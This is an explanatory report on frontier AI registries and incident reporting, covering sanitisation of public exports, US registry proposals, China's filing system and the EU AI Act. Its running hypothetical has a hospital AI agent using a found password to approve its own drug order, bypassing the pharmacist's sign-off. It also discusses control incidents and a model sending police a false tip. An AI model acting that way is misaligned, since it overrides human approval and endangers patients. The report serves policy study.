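# Public registries of frontier AI systems and incidents, and how sensitive details are removed before publication

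## Registries, incident files and public exports: the basic terms

A public registry of frontier AI is an official record, open to outside readers, of frontier models and the company responsible for each. Some designs also record what has gone wrong with the models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the amount of computing used in training, and California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Governments have built parts of such a registry and proposed others. Much of the information they collect is confidential when it arrives, so the public sees a version with some details removed. How much outsiders can learn from that version depends on who removed the details and why.

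The word "registry" is used for two kinds of record, which this report calls system registries and incident files. A system registry is an official list of AI models or their developers, with facts about each, whether or not they have been involved in an incident. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, lists what government registries show: a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the techniques behind it and the parties responsible. An incident file is a collection of reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. Turri proposes linking the two so that readers could follow a system through its whole lifecycle. Otherwise, someone reading about a failure may have no way to tell whether the model is still in use or has failed before in another company's product.

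An export is any information from a registry or incident file that is released to outside readers. It may be a searchable list, a downloadable file or a few paragraphs in an annual summary. Sanitisation means removing or altering sensitive details before export. When a field is blank, outside readers usually can't tell whether the government never received the information or is withholding it.

Reporting, sharing and disclosure are different things, though people also use the words interchangeably. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a comparison of safety-critical industries that appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, distinguishes them by the direction in which information moves. A report goes from a party that knows about an event to an institution that oversees such events. Sharing goes back and forth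 among many parties. Disclosure goes from one holder to many readers, so a public export is disclosure. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes much the same distinction between sharing and reporting. It adds that companies will share less in a forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

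### Harm, near miss and routine bug

Suppose a hospital reorders drugs with an AI agent, a program that uses a frontier model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent is allowed to draft orders, but a pharmacist must approve each one. One night the agent comes across a pharmacist's saved password, logs in with it and approves its own order, which cancels the next morning's insulin delivery.

If the insulin doesn't arrive and patients miss doses, the hospital has a harm to report. If a clerk at the supplier calls about the odd cancellation and the van still leaves on time, the hospital has a near miss, which is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. If the agent writes the date in the wrong format, and someone retypes the order after the supplier's software rejects it, that is a routine bug and belongs only in the hospital's own fault log.

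Wei and Heim add two earlier stages. The agent's readiness to use any password it finds is a hazard. Running that agent on a network where it can reach a password is a situation, which could lead to an accident. They call hazards and situations "issues" and keep "incident" for near misses and harms, because different people find them. A tester can discover an issue before anything has happened, while incidents appear only once the system is in real-world use.

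*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US federal guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident differently, as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. By that definition, the pharmacy has an incident as soon as the agent uses the password, even if the insulin arrives. If the agent had tried an expired password, that would be a near miss. If an outsider had planted the instruction in an email, the event would not count as a control incident, because the agent would have been following an instruction.

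The same hospital event can be recorded as a near miss in one incident file, as an incident in another, and not at all in a third, so comparing totals from two files is of little use until someone has checked their definitions. The laws also use different terms. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", while the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents".

Whether mandatory incident files should include near misses is disputed. Near misses make up most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses can outnumber harms by 300 to one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research centre on AI governance, recommends making near misses reportable by law. The Frontier Model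 Forum would leave them to voluntary channels, arguing that broad triggers produce so many reports that serious ones get overlooked. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but its concern about volume is legitimate, and Wei and Heim find that near-miss schemes in other industries tend to be voluntary.

### Four kinds of sensitive detail

The hospital's record would contain details that someone would want to keep out of an export, and the reasons differ too much for a single rule to cover.

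Some details identify the people who reported an incident or were harmed by it. If an engineer at an AI company reports that her four-person team switched off a monitoring tool, the report can identify her even without her name. In the studies that Wei and Heim review, fear of identification is among the main reasons individuals stay silent, and it persists even when only the reporter knows who filed the report. A user whose private conversation with a chatbot is used as evidence has as much to lose, and may never have agreed to any report.

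Confidential business information is information, including trade secrets, that a company may lawfully ask a regulator to keep from competitors. According to a California State Senate press release on SB 53, the bill that became the state's frontier AI law, companies would disclose their safety protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". But the information a company wants to keep secret can also be what caused a failure. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to reveal their training data and other technical features, though safety learning may depend on those details.

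Hazard information is information that would help someone cause or repeat the harm. The clearest AI example is the exact wording of a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. With ordinary software, the usual practice is to publish such details after a patch is released. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix within the model itself. Waiting is therefore less effective for AI, because there may be no date after which the prompt reliably stops working.

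Incident reports can also contain admissions usable in court. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. In one case he describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September, and the department heard in early October. A safety researcher can use those dates to measure how well the monitoring works, while a lawyer can use them as evidence of delay. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Companies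 can protect themselves more easily by writing less down.

### Five ways to sanitise a record

Redaction means blacking out or deleting specific passages or fields. The hospital's report might be published without the paragraph about the password, but readers could at least see from the gap that something was removed.

De-identification removes details that reveal which person or organisation a record concerns, for example by replacing a hospital's name with "a large hospital". It can fail through re-identification, in which a reader works out who the record concerns by combining it with another source, such as a local news story about an insulin shortage.

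Aggregation means publishing totals or patterns instead of individual records. For example, a registry might report nine cases this year in which agents used passwords that nobody gave them. This hides a lot of detail, including how each incident happened, so readers learn little beyond how often such incidents occur.

Delay holds a record back until publication does less damage, for instance until every hospital with the same agent has changed its settings.

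Tiered access gives different readers different versions of a record. The regulator might hold the full record, other hospitals the technical account and the public a summary. The federal guidance on control incidents sets out separate practices for affected parties, government and the public. The guidance itself is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means it may be shared without restriction. The label comes from a traffic-light scheme that cybersecurity staff use to tell recipients how far they may share something. The Frontier Model Forum restricts access much more tightly. Under an agreement of March 2025, its member firms tell one another about jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other flaws, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the sharing has produced "concrete safety and security improvements", but outsiders don't get the cases behind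 that claim.

### Learning, accountability and security

People want incident files for three purposes, and each calls for a different export.

Learning from failures depends on candid reports. When Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot in October 2026, he argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay inside one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In the pharmacy case, the most useful sentence in the record may be the pharmacist's admission that she saved her password on a shared computer. Accountability requires naming the hospital, the developer and perhaps the pharmacist, but security requires withholding how the agent got past the approval step, at least while other hospitals have the same weakness.

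Learning and accountability are the goals that conflict most. Wei and Heim report that systems pursuing both are rare in practice because the two goals favour opposite designs. Companies will volunteer few reports to the agency that fines them. But fear of exposure can also do some good. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under laws that made firms report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice.

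One compromise is a safe harbour, a promise that a report made in good faith will bring less punishment or none. GovAI recommends piloting this for frontier developers. A safe harbour encourages candour but reduces accountability, and the size of the reduction depends on how much conduct the promise covers. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with several goals may need several systems, each built for one goal. A drawback is that separate systems can overlap, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

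### The Wei and Heim framework

Wei and Heim began with 22 candidate industries drawn from 11 earlier articles. They kept those with public, well-documented reporting systems that took reports from at least two kinds of party and did not exist mainly for emergencies. Nine industries met these criteria: nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The excluded industries included cars and chemicals. Wei and Heim then used the literature on the nine industries to derive seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make.

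| Dimension | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability |
| Actors | Who submits (users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments) and who receives |
| Type of incident | Safety (harm to people, property or the environment), rights, or security (an outsider exploits the system) |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
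| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim then classified real systems along these lines. Their table covers seven of the nine industries, because reporting in healthcare and workplace safety was too scattered to classify. Their method was a structured reading of mostly American documents. It can show which features are common and what practitioners credit for success, but it does not test whether one design prevents more accidents than another. They also say they did not do a full cost-benefit analysis.

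According to research on enforcement, mandatory reports mostly concern severe harms, go to regulators and serve accountability. Mandates increase reporting. By one estimate, device manufacturers that are required to report file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But companies can evade loosely worded mandates. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

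Voluntary reporting covers what mandatory reporting misses, mainly near misses and issues. Most commentators recommend modeling AI reporting on the American aviation scheme, which NASA runs for the regulator and which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim are cautious about copying it, with good reason. A similar railway scheme, also run by NASA, signed up 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely, their staff have almost no unions to act as partners, and the harms are spread across many industries.

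Wei and Heim find that the need for anonymity depends on who is reporting. Individuals who fear reprisal may need it. Companies reporting under a mandate mostly do so either openly or in confidence, where only some trusted parties know who they are. If a report is fully anonymous, an investigator can't go back to the reporter with questions. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, 21 did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous.

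The framework is less useful for exports. Its anonymity dimension covers only the reporter, and its last dimension records whether a system discloses information to the public, but not what the disclosed version omits. Two systems could match on all seven dimensions even if one published full narratives and the other published only a single annual total.

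## National registries of AI models: the American proposals and China's filing system

In 2023 only the companies that trained the most capable AI models knew how big those models were, what data had gone into them and how they had performed in safety tests. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments get this information by requiring developers to register. Hadfield is a University of Toronto professor who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the proposal, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

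Developers would have to register models starting slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. They would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the model itself and the data files. In the United States, the office could be part of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

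Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal for both developers and customers to use an unregistered model. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, and a company that lost its registration for a deceptive filing would lose its customers. Hadfield and colleagues also expect harmless developers to comply, which would free officials to look harder at those who don't. That could work for a company that sells access to its model, but a developer that keeps a model for its own use has no customers to ask for proof, and officials may never learn that the model exists.

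The proposal included no safety tests or licences. It also differed from the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have had developers enter details of their models in a public database.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, was a partial step toward a national registry. According to Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024), developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. No model had crossed the threshold when the order came out, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

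### The 2024 design

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a longer report with the same title, turned the 2023 sketch into a full design. Hadfield was a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It learned from at least 10^14 tokens, the fragments of text or other data that a model processes.
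- It uses at least 10^12 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while running.
- Its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data about a dangerous field or has proved able to make dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to leave out every model deployed before January 2024.

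McKernon and colleagues would have developers file before giving the public access to a model, which is later than in the industries they use for comparison. American drug makers register a new drug before clinical trials begin, pesticide makers register before manufacturing, and nuclear plants face review from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues accept that an AI model can also do harm before release, if it escapes control in testing or someone steals it. But a developer can't report final capabilities or computing totals halfway through training, and many experimental models never reach the public. The registry would, however, miss a powerful model that a company used only internally.

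It is hard to decide what counts as a new model, because developers keep altering old ones. At least fifty models are now called GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar versions into a family and file a complete record only for the most capable. A later version would need its own full filing if it exceeded that model by, for example, 20% in size, computing, training data or a dangerous capability. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

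| Field | What the developer would file |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Legal name, business number, address and emergency contact |
| Deployment | Names of the model and its versions, launch date, and whether each version is on the market or recalled |
| Purpose | What the model does, in a few plain sentences, with major alternative uses and links to public documentation |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code |
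| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
| Compute | Operations used in training and any later retraining, accurate to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data picked from a list |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, and notable innovations |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the name of any cloud provider |
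| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer has run |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after launch, what triggers a response, and when it would alert the government |

Some of the omissions are concessions. The developer would not have to run any particular safety test, because McKernon and colleagues considered the available tests too immature to make compulsory. It would also not have to disclose where its data centres are. Their summary lists the "provenance" of training data among the fields, but their detailed recommendations leave it out because they expected AI companies to fight hard to keep their sources secret. Under the detailed version, officials could learn that a model was trained on audio of human voices without learning whose voices they were.

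The design also leaves out incidents. Developers would describe how they monitor for incidents, but the incident reports themselves might go into a separate database that officials could link to the registry. This would fit Turri's proposal to link systems and incidents.

### Almost everything confidential

McKernon and colleagues would at first keep every field in the table confidential, visible only to approved officials. The public could use a search page to check whether a developer has registered a particular model. Each registered model would have a unique identifier, and its developer could display a certificate or logo.

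The search page is meant to make the ban on unregistered models workable by letting businesses check whether a model is registered. It would be of little other use. For example, a hospital choosing a model for its drug-ordering agent could confirm that the developer had registered it, but the page would not show whether the developer had since recalled it.

By the reasoning in the American proposals, several fields could be public without much harm. Ordinary company registers already publish most of the developer's details, and the documentation links lead to public pages. The proposals give more weight to the risks of publishing model size, computing power, data quantities and architecture, which could help competitors and speed up a race between them. Test results could show an attacker how to get dangerous help out of a model.

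McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that would start out more closed than the ones they cite as precedents. Europe's chemicals registry, REACH, publishes a substance's classification and labelling but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a drug's approval status but protects proprietary trial data. McKernon and colleagues give practical reasons for the difference: publication raises legal questions that take time to settle, AI companies would resist it, and a private registry faces less public scrutiny. Avoiding scrutiny is a strange reason to favour a design for a government record meant to improve accountability. The other two reasons justify a delay, but the design sets no date for making any field public.

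### China's working example

China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021. It initially targeted the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media, and the government extended it to generative AI over the next two years. A service has to file if it has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. McKernon and colleagues describe the registry's main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption. China's registry is therefore much broader than a frontier registry, although it too can omit a powerful model that only its developer uses.

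In China, a company with a generative AI product usually files the algorithm with the national internet regulator and the service with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Under the 2021 rules, providers had to submit their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication.

The generative AI filing requires much more. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, lists a security self-assessment, the keywords that the service filters, the rules for labelling training data, and test questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* confirms that providers must submit a safety assessment report when they file. According to the consultancy, the whole process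 takes three to six months, with two rounds of official review.

A process in which companies wait months for officials to finish reading their filings seems closer to licensing than to registration. Two leading scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article on the filing system, disagree about whether it works that way. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now need only register their security assessments and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan says that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If the consultancy's timetable is right, Sheehan's account is more accurate for companies that train their own models. China's experience shows that a government can run a large list of AI services, but it is a poor guide to what a lighter registry would cost, because the American proposals explicitly rule out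 a licence.

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions that run on models already filed. The regulator added 133 services in those two months, including three that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction.

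The list has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, reports 64 services for December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 by the end of February 2026, so the eight months to October brought 449 more, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals don't measure how many capable models China has, because a minor chatbot counts the same as a frontier system. They also include only completed filings, so they don't show how many companies tried and failed.

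Outsiders can still learn a lot from a plain list. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the regulator's algorithm records into one spreadsheet to examine how fast the industry was growing, where companies were building their tools and which were building the most. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) looked for clues to the government's approach in the registry's user manual, since even a blank form shows what officials want to know.

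China's labelling rule is the most useful feature of its filing system for anyone following up an incident. A live application must display the name and filing or registration number of the model it uses, in a prominent place or on its product page. A user who gets dangerous advice from a Chinese app can therefore trace the app to a filed model without the developer's help.

### Epoch AI's unofficial registry

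Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of notable AI models from many countries, but it cannot require anyone to file. Its staff collect figures on training compute, parameter count and training data size from papers, company announcements and other public sources, and estimate some of the missing figures.

An outsider can often estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is to multiply these two numbers by each other and by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and, by Epoch's estimate, about 1.6 × 10^13 training tokens. The rule gives roughly 3.9 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold.

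When a company publishes neither number, estimates must rely on weaker evidence. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put OpenAI's o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and the smaller o1-mini at about 100 billion. Microsoft may have released these figures by accident, and they may be wrong. Epoch grades its confidence in an entry's figures with labels ranging from "confident" to "speculative", and a reader who copies a figure without its label can easily mistake a guess for a measurement.

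McKernon and colleagues used data from Epoch's unofficial registry to set the thresholds for their proposed official one. Some developers don't disclose how many parameters are active when a model runs, so McKernon and colleagues could only infer that no existing model reached their limit of 10^12. A government with legal powers could require developers to report the number. But under the American design only officials could see these better figures, whereas anyone can read and dispute Epoch's.

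### Registering models or companies

The design relies on training compute as a sign of danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it is a bad one. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model reasons before it answers, and it does better with more computing power and time per question. A count of training operations does not capture that improvement. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

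People can also disagree about how to count the computing used to train a model. Developers train models on text that other models have written, and it isn't obvious whether the computing used to write that text should count. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point, and the repeated work might count once or twice. So two states could copy the same threshold into law and still disagree about which models it covers.

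McKernon and colleagues concede part of this. They cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the compute after about two and a half years. They propose revising the thresholds regularly, using several triggers together, and switching to tests of dangerous capabilities when those are good enough. But the other triggers have a similar weakness. If the Microsoft figure is right, o1-mini would also have fallen far below the parameter limit.

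The objection is weaker against a registry than against a law like SB 1047, which would have made developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. If a registry includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and no one has yet found a better technical proxy, as Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say.

They would rather have the law cover companies. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Such a law could address dangers that have little to do with any single model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. It could also cover two models that are dangerous only together, such as a skilled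 autonomous agent and a weaker model with detailed knowledge of biological weapons.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI model is more like a drug or a bank. McKernon and colleagues draw many of their comparisons from drugs, chemicals and medical devices, which a government can register because they stay much the same after they leave the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to financial firms, whose products can suddenly become risky if the firm's own processes fail. Deployed models change constantly, which favours the bank comparison, but the drug comparison fits open-weight models better because the developer can't change the copies other people have made.

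A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to developers who spend far less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have "any very good answer" for how to regulate them.

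A registry could combine the two approaches fairly well by using spending to decide which companies have to file, then having each company list its models. New York has since chosen to register developers, but someone investigating an incident also needs to know which model was involved. If companies decide what counts as a separate model, they will be tempted to put everything in one entry. McKernon and colleagues anticipate this with a rule that the strictest requirement on any model in a family applies to all of them.

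### Small developers, open models and spies

Few small developers could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the main threshold would exclude most of them. The threshold for dangerous fields is a thousand times lower and could cover a university group with a biology model. McKernon and colleagues try to limit the burden by asking mostly for information developers already have and tying fines to annual turnover.

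Open models raise a different difficulty because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies. McKernon and colleagues think governments may need stricter rules for such models. They also report the argument that openness lets outsiders examine the models and spreads power over AI beyond a few companies. Their registry is neutral on openness and records which parts of a model are open. But its ban on unregistered models would be hard to enforce against thousands of modified copies. China's second list suggests a partial remedy. A company that uses an already filed model files simpler papers with a local office, relying on the original developer's filing. This works best when the company gets the model through the developer's service, because a retrained copy may have lost its safeguards.

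Espionage is the hardest problem for a full registry. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office by hackers based in China. They would secure the registry against attack, but their best protection is to collect less. The government would never hold model weights or data centre addresses, and the description of each model's architecture would be too general for anyone to copy the model from it.

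They are less careful with test results. Their example of an evaluation filing includes successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and, where possible, the result of each individual test. A single breach of the registry could then give a thief working attacks on every leading model. The registry could instead record which tests a developer ran, when, and how often the safeguards failed, and leave the attacks with the developer until an official asks for them.

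## The EU's public lists and confidential incident reports

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, divides the functions of a frontier registry among several records. The European Commission must publish a list of the most capable models. It also runs a mostly public database of AI systems that companies sell for sensitive uses, such as policing or managing workers. Reports of serious incidents go to regulators in confidence. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, trimmed the database and postponed many of the rules behind it.

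### The list of the most capable models

The Act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, such a model must have "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took almost four times the European threshold but well under the American one.

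The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It must consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. This power partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that a training-compute threshold misses models like o1-mini, although using it depends on officials noticing such a model.

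Under *Article 52*, whose text the European Commission publishes, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. A developer may therefore have to give notice before it finishes training the model, which is earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed. It can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons.

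The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list and doesn't say what it should contain, so model names alone would probably comply. Even that would be more useful than the search page in the American design, because readers could browse it without knowing which model to look for.

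No such list seems to be public as of early December 2026, and the Commission's page on Article 52 links to none. Developers' duties under this part of the Act took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Trade secrets don't explain the delay well, since companies advertise the names of most of these models. They are a better reason for leaving out a model still in training, because an entry would reveal it to competitors before launch.

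The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on unreleased models.

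Even a complete list might leave out models that developers keep for themselves. The commentary argues that developers could dispute whether the Act's safety duties cover a model that escapes during internal testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some of the Act's text supports covering these models. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from "the development" of general-purpose models, and the two-week notice can fall due before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the European list could have the same gap as the American and Chinese registries.

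### What officials, customers and the public learn about a model

The Act tiers access to most other facts about a model. The AI Office can ask for technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, parameter count, training compute, energy use, test results and the provenance of its training data. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, which includes the architecture, parameter count and data provenance but need not include the training compute or test results. The developer can withhold trade secrets from this version. The public gets a summary of the training content, which the developer writes from a Commission template.

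The officials' version resembles the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, and it includes the data provenance that they expected companies to contest. But the developer keeps the file and hands it over only on request. A thief could therefore steal less from the Commission, though officials may have to start by requesting basic facts about the model after an incident.

### The database of high-risk systems

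The EU database includes AI systems based on their use, regardless of how much computing power went into them. Article 49 requires companies to register a "high-risk" system before they sell it, and public bodies to register when they use one. Companies must also register systems that they sell in sensitive fields but consider exempt, for example because the systems only prepare work for a person to check.

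| Entry | Main contents | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk system | Company and contact details; trade name, purpose, inputs and basic logic; whether it is on sale or recalled; countries; certificate and instructions | Anyone |
| System the company considers exempt | Company and contact details; trade name, purpose and status; the exemption it relies on | Anyone |
| Use by a public body | Contact details; link to the company's entry; summaries of the effects on fundamental rights and personal data | Anyone |
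| System for police, migration, asylum or border control | A shortened version of the entries above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Test in real-world conditions | Names, description of the system, summary of the test plan, any suspension | Officials, and the public if the company agrees |

Systems for critical infrastructure are missing from this table because companies register them with national governments instead.

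The public entries are fairly detailed and include a recall field, so a buyer can check whether a company has withdrawn a system. The American search page would not have shown this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, which reproduces the law's texts, includes a passage calling for a free database that the public can search by keyword.

However, no field in the database requires a company to name the model underlying its system, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in frontier models. If one model caused failures in three hiring tools, a reader might find all three entries and still not see the connection. China handles this better by requiring an application to display the name and number of its model.

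### The restricted section

AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that the public can't see. The European Commission's welcome page for the database, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes them as "security-relevant systems" visible only to supervisory authorities. The Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems, often data protection regulators, have access.

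In the EU database, even the entry that officials see is reduced, whereas most forms of tiered access give officials the full record and everyone else a reduced copy. The officials' entry omits the description of the system's data and logic, the certificate and the instructions. When a police force registers its use of a system, the entry also omits the summaries of how the system affects people's rights and personal data. The database therefore holds less about a police system than about a program for ranking job applicants.

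Supervisors can ask for further documents, but the Act restricts access if a police or immigration authority built the system itself. The technical documentation then stays on the authority's premises, and only officials with the right security clearance can see it or take a copy.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a description of how a surveillance system picks its targets could help a suspect avoid it. But the rule hides whole entries, including the company's name and the system's existence, so a journalist who finds nothing about a police force can't tell whether it has any such system. The rule also covers software that helps officials assess asylum claims, as well as covert surveillance. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish even a count of the hidden entries.

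### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission originally proposed a bigger cut to the public section. Companies would no longer have had to register systems they considered exempt, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU's two data protection bodies objected that this would weaken accountability and public trust. Sixty civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals made the same objection in a joint letter, which is described in *AI Omnibus*, a statement by EDRi, a digital rights network that signed the letter.

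The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the final law kept the duty to register but removed two fields from these entries. Companies no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarise why they consider it exempt. Lawmakers said the change would cut compliance costs for systems that pose little risk, and noted that national authorities can still ask for the company's full assessment.

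Losing the summary matters because each company decides for itself whether its system is exempt, and the summary was the part an outsider could have checked against what the system does. Readers can now see which exemption a company relies on, but they have to take its word that the exemption applies. The removal had nothing to do with trade secrets or security. It also left an inconsistency in the law, since Article 49 still requires companies to include the deleted country field in the restricted section.

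Sources differ on when the registration requirement takes effect. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists registration as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that registration appears to have been delayed until the second half of 2027.

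The later date is probably closer to what will happen in practice. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company can argue that it has nothing to register yet. The Commission's database site is also still labeled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

Even after the rules take effect, the database will be incomplete for years. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

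### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

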